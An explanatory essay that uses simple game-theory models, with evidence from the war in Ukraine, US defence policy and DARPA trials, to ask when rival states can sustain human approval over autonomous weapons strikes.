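# Nash equilibria in military AI races: can states sustain human oversight of weapons against faster adversaries?

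## What are states choosing between?

Armed forces are fitting drones and missiles with software that can find, follow and attack targets. Some of these weapons can attack without a person approving the strike, and governments have to decide how much to allow this. What a government gains or loses by keeping a person in charge depends partly on what its rivals do. That makes the decision a subject for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

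A single drone attack shows the pressure. A Ukrainian pilot steers by a video link, and Russian jamming often cuts that link shortly before impact. A steep dive can also cut the link to a drone controlled by satellite, because its antenna turns away from the sky. If the drone can't guide itself, the pilot loses the shot. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have target lock, which Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (2026). The pilot finds and marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it for the last seconds even if the link drops. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalled a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and said he could not have hit it without such guidance.

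In these attacks a person has already picked the target, so jamming removes only the chance to call the attack off. Losing the link earlier is a harder problem. In NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* (2026), a Ukrainian commander describes drones that lost their satellite connection, and with it their video, on the way to Russian targets. Target lock doesn't help that far out unless somebody has already marked something to hit. A drone able to search for a target by itself could carry on, but no person would have decided what it struck.

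### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US military has used nearly this definition since November 2012, when Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The original definition ended with the words "by a human operator" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), has only "by an operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so removing "human" changed the meaning less than it appears to.

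The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous under that definition.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the target and decides to strike, even if the drone flies itself for most of the route. Nor is software that only proposes targets. It can sort through hours of footage and rank what it finds, but a person still has to act on the list. That person may still not exercise oversight, which requires a real ability to judge, approve, limit or stop an attack. An officer who clears a hundred proposals an hour without time to look at them provides little oversight.

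Most of the AI in use in Ukraine does one job at a time, such as recognising a vehicle, tracking it or steering the final approach to a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that these systems typically do not locate, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

Some exceptions have been reported, but they are hard to check. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, as autonomous. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (August 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition code in a wreck. The investigators belong to one side of the war, and such code shows only that a drone could have picked out a target, not that nobody had chosen one for it. Similar doubt applies to the Turkish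 Kargu-2 in Libya, which some analysts called fully autonomous on the basis of a 2021 UN report. The manufacturer disputes that description.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe human oversight of a weapon by where a person stands in relation to its decision loop. With a person *in the loop*, each attack needs that person's approval. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless the person stops it. With people *out of the loop*, nobody approves the individual attack or is in a position to stop it.

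Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and "on the loop" with its "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". A weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself still counts as autonomous even if a supervisor is watching and can abort the attack.

The match is rough because approval can cover more than one target. Under the directive, an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt them one by one.

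Oversight comes in degrees. A pilot who approves each shot controls what the weapon hits and when. A commander can instead approve a mission, with limits on its duration, its area and the kind of target, and let the weapon select targets within those limits. The tighter the limits, the more control the commander keeps. A commander who allows a weapon ten minutes over a military airfield, with radar vehicles as the only permitted target, keeps far more control than one who allows it a week over a district full of roads and villages. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or return to an operator for further input.

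A human supervisor's ability to abort an attack depends on the link to the weapon, the information available and the time left to act. A supervisor with a clear picture and half a minute to spare may stop a bad attack, but can't intervene if the link is cut. Jamming therefore weakens oversight by humans "on the loop", who can abort an attack, as well as by humans "in the loop", who must approve it.

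The hardware also doesn't determine how much control a person has over a weapon. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate in swarms, as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of procedure could quickly turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon.

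A simple model reduces these options to two. A state can *restrain*, which means keeping human approval of attacks, or *automate*, which means letting weapons attack without it. Under this simplification, a tightly bounded mission in which the weapon selects the targets counts as automation, although it may preserve more human oversight than having a person hurriedly approve each target.

### "Appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control

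The central rule of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't ban removing the human, though people often read it that way. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS, 2026), a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

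The 2023 text contains no such requirement. It sets out how an autonomous weapon can win approval: three senior officials must agree before formal development and three again before fielding, after checks on testing, safety and legality. Some autonomous weapons skip this review, among them supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time, provided they aim at objects rather than people. In cases of urgent military need the deputy secretary can waive the review altogether. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rapid update of these procedures, to the alarm of the US senator Gallego (2026).)

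The U.S. Department of Defense did not define "appropriate" human judgment. The glossary has entries for "failure", "fielding" and "target selection" but none for "human judgment". It doesn't specify how much an operator must know about a target, how long the operator must have to think, or whether a commander's decision to launch is enough judgment for everything that follows. The U.S. mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a gun that shoots down missiles a few seconds from a ship leaves no time for deliberation, and few people want any in that case. But a standard that varies with the setting also allows less human judgment as adversaries get faster.

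Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". After the Geneva talks closed in November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, Anews (2026) reported that the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control. This standard is stricter, since some weapons would fail it however carefully a ministry had reviewed them. But nobody has settled how much control is meaningful, so two governments could endorse the phrase while disagreeing about whether approving a bounded mission satisfies it. Under either wording, we cannot tell from a state's promise to keep humans responsible whether it has chosen restraint or automation.

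### Best replies and equilibrium

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) draws a parallel with financial markets, where firms competing on speed handed trading to software that acts in milliseconds. This contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swing sharply within moments.

Suppose two trading firms each decide whether to keep a human check on large orders or drop it to trade faster. The firms are the *players*, and keeping or dropping the check are their *choices*. A *payoff* is a number for how well a player does overall. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists Firm A's first.

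| | Firm B keeps the check | Firm B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the check** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm A drops the check** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A *best reply* is the choice that earns a player most, given what the other player does. If B keeps its check, A earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If B drops its check, A earns 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. Dropping the check is A's best reply either way, and the same holds for B.

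A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one here is for both firms to drop the check, because a firm that went back to checking by itself would fall from 2 to 1. Both firms would prefer to keep the check and get 3 each, but that is not an equilibrium, because each could move from 3 to 4 by dropping the check while the other kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

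An equilibrium is an outcome that lasts, whether or not anyone likes it, so a good outcome can be one too. Suppose unchecked errors hurt a firm so badly that dropping the check alone gives it a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4. Keeping the check is now the best reply to a firm that keeps it (3 against 2.5), and dropping it is still the best reply to a firm that drops it (2 against 1). Both firms keeping the check and both dropping it are therefore equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

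Outside intervention can also change the payoffs. If a regulator fines any firm that drops the check 2 points, a lone dropper in the table earns 2, two droppers earn 0 each, and keeping the check becomes each firm's best choice whatever the other does. Scharre notes that financial regulators introduced "circuit breakers", automatic halts in trading when prices move too fast. In the toy market, such a halt might raise the payoff from mutual dropping from 2 to 2.5, which makes the bad equilibrium less harmful but gives neither firm a reason to leave it. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to create either kind of measure themselves.

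The payoffs also reflect only what matters to the players. A flash crash hurts savers who aren't players, and harm to a civilian under a drone counts in a game between states only as far as those states care about it. Whether a state that automates alone ends up like the firm with a payoff of 4 or the one with 2.5 depends on combat, accidents and politics, so we can't work it out from the mathematics.

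### Is it an arms race?

Scharre argues that the competition in military AI is not an arms race, though politicians and journalists routinely call it one. He objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that spending on it does not fit the term. He uses the definition of the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 reserved "arms race" for rivals of comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of the rivalry itself. Normal growth was about 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. This compares a share with a growth rate, but his point holds because doubling a sum that small would have added less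 than one percentage point to the growth of the whole budget.

The figure is old, and Wallace's threshold is one of several that scholars use. Governments have also given these weapons higher priority since then. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the first new command since 2019 according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A new command is good evidence of competition to adopt the technology, but it doesn't show rates of spending. Supporting or refuting Scharre's argument about those rates would require newer figures.

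Scharre still thinks the competition can do harm. He prefers to call it a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised this worry when he asked what the United States would do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster, even if they decided badly. Scharre accepts that the competition might be called an "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use for predators and prey that both get faster without either gaining on the other.

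The label concerns him because officials who believe they are in a race may cut testing to win it. Schedule pressure can lead to the same cuts without any foreign rival. For example, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash killing 19 people.

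## How much advantage does removing the human give?

Work's question about rivals whose machines make fast but bad decisions assumes that speed can make up for poor judgment. How often that is true depends on the kind of fighting. A ship's crew may have a minute to stop a missile, and spending ten seconds of it on approval could lose them the ship. Officers planning a raid on a refinery may have weeks, so the same delay would make no difference.

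Two quantities describe the pressure to automate. The *speed gain*, g, is what a state gains by automating while its rival shows restraint. The *speed loss*, l, is what a state loses by showing restraint while its rival automates. Automating also has an *own cost*, c, in accidents, unlawful harm, and political or moral damage. Nobody has measured any of these directly. The available evidence is a mix of hit rates, trials and accident reports, which is good enough to judge whether g and l are large or small in a given task.

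Removing the human gives a weapon two separate advantages, so calling the benefit "speed" is a little misleading. A weapon that doesn't wait for approval reacts sooner. It can also work without a radio link or an operator of its own, which helps even in a slow attack. For example, a drone that circles for an hour with its link jammed and then hits a truck doesn't need fast reactions. Cases like this show only that links fail and operators are scarce, yet people often cite them as evidence that war has become too fast for humans.

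### Missile and drone defence

Human delay is most harmful in missile defence. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds. If a ship's radar picks it up 20 kilometres away, the crew has about a minute to notice it, identify it, fire, and fire again after a miss. If several missiles came from different directions, the crew would have too little time to approve each shot.

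Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have had automatic air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Once people switch on the automatic mode, the system detects and shoots down whatever comes in. But he added that forces have rarely used these modes in combat, so there is little evidence of how well they work.

Attack drones are slower. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 reaches 500 to 600 km/h, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). At 600 km/h, it flies about 800 metres in the five seconds an operator might take to confirm a target. That delay matters little if radar has followed the drone for several minutes. The operator of the Ukrainian interceptor described in the same article selects the target with one click, and the interceptor then flies out, recognises the drone and steers into it. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo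 Fedorov, said the system automates 95 per cent of the interception. This figure refers to the share of the work, not the share of drones shot down, and a person still decides whether to attack.

*AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes a similar division of labour at a test by the manufacturer SkyFall. The software spotted a decoy long before the pilot could have. The pilot then flew closer, ordered the interceptor to follow the decoy, and pressed a button for the final strike. SkyFall claimed dozens of AI-assisted hits since November 2025, among thousands of interceptions, so pilots without such help still made nearly all of them.

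Ukraine's General Staff put the interception rate for Geran-4 drones at nearly 60 per cent over three months. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* lists the limiting factors as weather, the intensity of attacks and a shortage of missiles. It doesn't list slow approval, although a military has little reason to publicise its own delays. There is clearer evidence of a shortage of operators. SkyFall can build 50,000 interceptors a month but finds it harder to train enough pilots, each of whom handles one mission at a time. If one pilot could supervise several interceptors, Ukraine could stop more drones without reacting faster to each one.

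### Air combat

Software's most famous victory over a human fighter pilot came in August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights between F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated seven rival programs and then beat an Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, but he flew these fights with a virtual-reality headset and a joystick. The Center for Public Integrity reported that he never fired a shot.

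Quick reactions explain only part of the program's score. Commentators quoted in Aviation Week's *DARPA* credited it with "superhuman aiming ability", which let it take difficult shots at high angles. C4ISRNET noted that it also had perfect information, which no pilot has in a real fight. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that it flew straight at its opponent in ways that training rules forbid. A simulated collision harms no one, so part of the program's advantage came from taking risks that a person in a cockpit would avoid.

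The trials were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which was meant to build trust in autonomy, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted them. Live flights followed in September 2023, when software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over. The flights showed that software could manoeuvre a real jet at close quarters, but the organisers didn't publish who won, so the flights can't be used to measure the software's advantage.

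Even if software had a large advantage in a dogfight, a state wouldn't have to drop human approval. A pilot could decide to attack a particular aircraft and then leave the flying and aiming to software. The machine's split-second advantage comes after that decision. Approval would be a greater disadvantage if an enemy appeared without warning at close range, but the 2020 trials didn't test how long a pilot needs to decide whether to fight.

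### Jammed drones near their targets

The war in Ukraine has produced far more data than any other, but most of it comes from vendors and combatants, who have an interest in the results. The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. That would cut the drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. CSIS based the figures on interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed that they were correct. It didn't publish a count of launches and hits.

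The improvement depends heavily on how skilled the human pilot is. Frontline operators told CSIS that success rates with small, cheap drones are 10 to 15 per cent for most missions, but 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. For a skilled pilot, a rise to 70 or 80 per cent would roughly double the hit rate rather than multiply it by five. In 2024, the Christian Science Monitor reported similar figures from a Ukrainian official, who put most units at 30 to 50 per cent and new pilots as low as 10.

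The CSIS figures also combine the two advantages of automation, reacting sooner and working without a link to the pilot. Pilots see their video two to three seconds late, and in that time a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Onboard software avoids this delay. But portable Russian jammers also cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, a zone that a drone flying at 100 km/h crosses in about ten seconds. Software helps there because it doesn't need the link. Without a breakdown of failures by cause, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from speed.

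Other reported hit rates are just as high but have weaker evidence behind them. DroneXL (2026) traced a direct-hit rate of "over 70%" for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, to a sales pamphlet. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives a success rate above 80 per cent for the Hornet, a longer-range drone, but the figure comes from a Russian Telegram channel. The channel has little reason to overstate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but Russians may never see many of the drones that miss. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reported that the first ten launches using a guidance module called the TFL-1 all hit. A module with a true hit rate of 80 per cent would achieve that about one time in nine, so ten launches can't establish that the TFL-1 almost never misses.

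The clearest published test comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a single course for seven manufacturers. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and attacked with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time would pass about nine times in ten. Six passes therefore suggest hit rates well above one half, at least on a test range. The ministry didn't say whether anyone jammed the drones, and it gave no results for human pilots on the same course.

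It also said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That could happen without any change in accuracy if Ukraine fielded ten times as many of the drones.

For comparison, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported 435,700 strike missions and 188,145 targets hit from September to November 2026, or about 43 targets for every 100 missions (UNIAN, *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record*, 2026). He didn't separate piloted from AI-guided drones, and one target may take several missions. Still, if much of that flying was manual, the best Ukrainian units are doing well above the 10 to 20 per cent that makes automation look impressive.

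Soldiers disagree about how well the technology works. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) follows a crew attacking warehouses near the Russian border after jammers had stopped two piloted drones. The crew chose a building and released a Bumblebee drone, which lost its signal during the dive but still hit the wall. Yet technicians in the same article call AI-enhanced weapons brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly. He expected more use of drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't cut that link and the pilot stays in control to the end, so these drones reduce what a state gains by automating.

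These figures are also a poor guide to g because, in the systems CSIS describes, the operator still confirms the target first. A state that requires human approval of every attack can therefore use these systems and keep most of the benefit.

The case for removing approval is stronger far from the front, where a link may fail before anyone has found a target. When new restrictions limited Starshield, the satellite service that many Ukrainian drones rely on, all missions using it reportedly failed after three days (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Nick Brown of the defence analysts Janes says the Hornet can already search for its own targets. He describes launching hundreds towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and letting AI direct them onto what they find (quoted in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).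 The drone analyst Zhluktenko, however, says a person marks the target first (reported in Dnes.bg, *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). If Brown is right, some Hornet flights count as automation in the model's sense, but no public figures give their hit rate separately from that of flights where a person chose the target.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of weapons that share information and divide work among themselves. Human approval could become a severe bottleneck in a large swarm. If 1,000 drones each found a target within the same minute and an operator needed ten seconds to judge each one, approving them all in that minute would take about 167 operators. Software could assign the targets almost at once.

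Scharre regards coordination as the main change. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 people alone, and a networked swarm wouldn't need those layers. It could attack from several sides and rearrange itself after losses. He expects this kind of warfare over the next several decades. The potential advantage is large, but CSIS found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine, so there are no combat data on how much of it an army would gain. A commander could also approve a whole group of targets at once, such as a tank formation, and lose much less time than calculated.

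### Cyber operations

Malicious code can copy itself across a network faster than a person can read the first alert. A defender who must approve every blocked connection will act too late, so the case for automatic defence is strong. Scharre notes that software doesn't have to wait for ships or fuel, and he expects cyber warfare to be among the areas where AI is adopted fastest.

The advantage for an attacker is less clear. A state that wants to enter a network unnoticed may prefer to work slowly, and a quick human approval before the final step need not ruin months of preparation. Some fast-moving attacks have also been limited by how quickly people could work. The Conficker worm spread by itself, but people designed each new variant as defenders adapted. Software that rewrote itself during an attack would remove that delay, and a human defender would then fall behind in every round. Governments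 publish too little about their operations for anyone to quantify the advantage for attackers or defenders.

### Planning strikes

American and Israeli forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. The average is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a decision, because planners can prepare target lists for months before a war and many teams can work in parallel. If each target needed half an hour of review, 63 teams could review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift.

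Software that finds and ranks targets can add to a target list faster than analysts can. If people still approve each strike, the attacks aren't autonomous, even when the approval is hurried. A high target count is therefore evidence of fast planning, or of many aircraft and missiles, and can't show that removing human approval would have given any advantage.

Human approval is almost no disadvantage against fixed targets. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone that has hit Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the mission minute by minute. An officer has time to review such a plan because a refinery doesn't move. A mobile missile launcher may leave within minutes, so a slow chain of approvals can let it escape. Even then, a commander can often recover the lost time by letting officers closer to the front approve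 strikes.

### Errors and their costs

The clearest warning comes from the Patriot, a highly automated American air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had wrongly classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. Its crew could have held fire, but with little time and no better information they trusted the classification, so having a person in the loop didn't prevent the shootdown. The two shootdowns don't give an accident rate for other automatic defences, because forces have used those so little in combat.

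Neither Ukraine nor Russia has published how often AI-guided weapons hit the wrong people or objects, so there are only scattered reports. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions misses when the lock-on software failed to account for small obstacles. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Varenikova reported that telling friendly troops from enemy ones remains a major challenge, even as SkyFall tests software that picks out individual people. Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones by sound, has a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent, according to the CSIS figures in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. That rate doesn't measure mistaken attacks, because a false alarm from a microphone wastes someone's attention.

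An enemy will also try to cause errors. CSIS reports that recognition software can recognize some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that engineers must keep retraining it as the enemy changes tactics. Until they retrain it for a new tactic, the software may attack a decoy or miss a real tank.

A weakness in a weapon's software exists in every copy. Human pilots make mistakes too, but they differ in training and temperament, and one may notice what another missed. A thousand drones running the same program are likely to misread the same unfamiliar object in the same way. Buying from different companies offers less protection than it seems to. SkyFall trained its interceptor software on more than 10,000 videos of Shahed interceptions, and dozens of other companies are using the same videos, according to Ukraine's defence technology hub, Brave1. Any gap in that footage could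 weaken all of their products. When two automated forces meet, one side's errors may also trigger errors on the other and escalate the fighting.

All of this raises c, which varies with the target. An automatic gun that fires at missiles over open sea is unlikely to hit civilians by mistake, but a drone searching roads for trucks will encounter many civilian vehicles.

### Where the gain and loss look large

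The speed gain and speed loss both look large in close-in missile defence and in defending computer networks, where waiting for approval can decide the outcome. They are probably also substantial for drones hunting moving vehicles far behind the front, although the advantage there comes mostly from not needing a communications link. Both could be largest for swarms, if armies learn to build them, and a state that insisted on approving each target might then lose badly to one that didn't.

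Both g and l look small for planning strikes on fixed targets. They also look small in the last seconds of a jammed drone's flight, as long as a person has chosen the target, because a restraining state can use the same guidance. They are probably small in dogfights too, since a pilot can approve the attack and let software fly it, but nobody has published results from live combat that would settle this.

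## When is mutual restraint a Nash equilibrium?

Mutual restraint is a Nash equilibrium if neither state would gain by automating alone, which means the speed gain g must not exceed the own cost c. The speed loss l doesn't affect this condition, because a state that is sure its rival will restrain has no reason to fear falling behind. Many arguments for automating rest on that fear, but it matters only when a state isn't sure what its rival will do. A small model shows how much doubt a state can have and still choose restraint.

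### The model

In a simple model, two states with the same payoffs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain or automate a given type of weapon. The results can differ when states are unequal or interact repeatedly, but the simple model shows what they depend on.

Payoffs are measured relative to mutual restraint, which is set at 0. A state that automates alone gains g from its speed advantage and loses c, so it gets g − c, while its rival gets −l. If both automate, neither gains a speed advantage, but each still loses c and also bears the joint loss e, so each gets −c − e. The table lists the first state's payoff first.

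| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0, 0 | −l, g − c |
| **State automates** | g − c, −l | −c − e, −c − e |

If the rival restrains, the state gets 0 by restraining and g − c by automating, so automating is its best reply when g exceeds c. If the rival automates, the state gets −l by restraining and −c − e by automating, so automating is its best reply when l exceeds c + e.

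The first test does not include the joint cost e, because that cost arises only if both states automate. A government may therefore automate first even if it fears a clash between two automated forces.

The two tests each have two possible outcomes, which gives four cases. The examples are guesses about which case real weapons might fit, since nobody has measured the payoffs.

| Case | Does g exceed c? | Does l exceed c + e? | Possible example | Equilibria |
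|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is dominant | No | No | Planned strikes on fixed targets | Both restrain |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Drone swarms held by two states content with their borders | Both restrain; both automate; one mixed |
| Chicken | Yes | No | Armed drones of two nuclear powers over a disputed strait | Either state automates while the other restrains; one mixed |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Drones hunting supply trucks in a long war | Both automate |

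A choice is *dominant* if it is best whatever the rival does. Restraint is probably dominant for a planned strike on a refinery, because skipping the review would save little useful time and a mistake would still be damaging.

Swarms could produce a stag hunt between two neighbours that don't want each other's land. Neither would gain much from being able to overrun the other, so g is small. But a state that faced a swarm without one of its own might lose the war, so l is large.

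An arms race is a game of Chicken only if each state does worst when both give up human oversight. Suppose two nuclear powers fly armed drones over the same strait. If only one lets its drones fire without human approval, it can drive the other's away. If both do, one misread manoeuvre could start a war, and each would rather lose the strait than run that risk.

In a long war, drones that find and attack supply trucks by themselves could make g and l large. The extra escalation cost may be small because the sides are already fighting. The game then looks like a prisoner's dilemma, unless the drones hit so many civilian vehicles that c exceeds g.

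The *mixed* equilibria need some algebra. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two choices. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraining earns the state −(1 − p)l on average, and automating earns it p(g − c) − (1 − p)(c + e). The two are equal when p has this value:

p* = (l − c − e) / (l − g − e)

The formula covers both the stag hunt and chicken. In the other two cases, one choice is always better, so no probability makes a state indifferent. Defence ministries don't choose at random, so p* is more useful as a measure of trust. In a stag hunt, a state should restrain if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above p*. In chicken, it should restrain if it thinks that probability is *below* p*, because the rival will then probably automate, and it would be disastrous if both did.

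In the model, mutual automation is always worse than mutual restraint because the speed gains cancel. This is doubtful for a gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship. Such a gun protects its own crew whatever the other navy does, so both navies may prefer that both have one. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock. There is no dilemma because neither side wants mutual restraint. This may be part of the reason governments have accepted automatic ship defences for decades.

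### Two worked cases

Let c = 2 and e = 1. These numbers, like all the payoffs here, are invented for illustration. The two cases below differ only in g.

| Outcome for one state | g = 4, l = 5 | g = 1, l = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It automates alone | 2 | −1 |
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| Both automate | −3 | −3 |
| The rival automates alone | −5 | −5 |

With g = 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Automating raises a state's payoff from 0 to 2 if the rival restrains, and from −5 to −3 if the rival automates. Even a fully believed promise of restraint from the rival therefore doesn't change the state's choice. Both states automate and get −3, although mutual restraint would have given each 0.

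With g = 1 the game is a stag hunt. A state that trusts its rival has no reason to automate, because 0 is better than −1. One that distrusts its rival does, because −3 is better than −5. How much trust does it need? If the chance of the rival's restraint is p, restraining earns −5(1 − p) on average. Automating earns −p − 3(1 − p). Restraining is at least as good when:

−5 + 5p ≥ −3 + 2p

This simplifies to 3p ≥ 2, so the state should restrain if it thinks the chance that its rival will restrain is at least 2/3. The state loses 2 points if it restrains and the rival automates, and 1 point if it automates and the rival restrains, so it needs odds of at least two to one that the rival will restrain.

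Mutual restraint can therefore be an equilibrium and still be hard to reach. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will restrain should still automate. If the rival reasons in the same way, both automate and each sees its suspicion confirmed. According to Axios' *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, Paul Scharre has given a similar warning that the reflex to treat AI as an arms race is creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. Such a prophecy is a serious danger in a stag hunt, but it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would automate anyway.

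The threshold also rises steeply as the temptation g grows. If g goes from 1 to 1.9, just below the own cost of 2, the required chance rises from 67 to 95 per cent. Restraint is still an equilibrium in the model, but few governments are that sure of what a rival will do.

Making mutual automation more frightening does not reliably produce mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 4, raising e from 1 to 6 lowers each state's payoff from mutual automation to −8, which is worse than the −5 it gets if left behind, so the game becomes chicken. Mutual restraint is still not an equilibrium, because each state would rather automate alone and get 2. In the mixed equilibrium, each state restrains with probability 3/5, so both restrain 36 per cent of the time and both automate, the worst outcome, 16 per cent of the time.

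### Gain and fear

The political scientist Robert Jervis worked out much of this logic for arms in general. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma and wrote that the prisoner's dilemma has "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". In the model, g measures the offensive incentive, which is gain, and l measures the defensive incentive, which is fear. A stag hunt has only the defensive incentive. Each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and automates only because it suspects that the other will automate.

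Officials can easily confuse the two games. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia didn't, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built and Britain didn't, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent the money for nothing. The memo favoured building but, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

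The memo covered whether Britain should build if Russia did, but not whether Britain would still want to build if Russia did not. A defence ministry that asks only what happens if the enemy automates first will make the same mistake and recommend automation in a stag hunt as readily as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma. This fits the model if we separate whether restraint is an equilibrium from whether states reach it. A large l can't make automation the best reply to restraint, but it does mean a state must be more confident that its rival will show restraint. In the stag hunt above, doubling l from 5 to 10 raises the threshold from 2/3 to 7/8, and cutting it to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/2. A state may therefore benefit from making its rival less vulnerable. Some American defence analysts argued in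 the late 1950s and early 1960s that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack.

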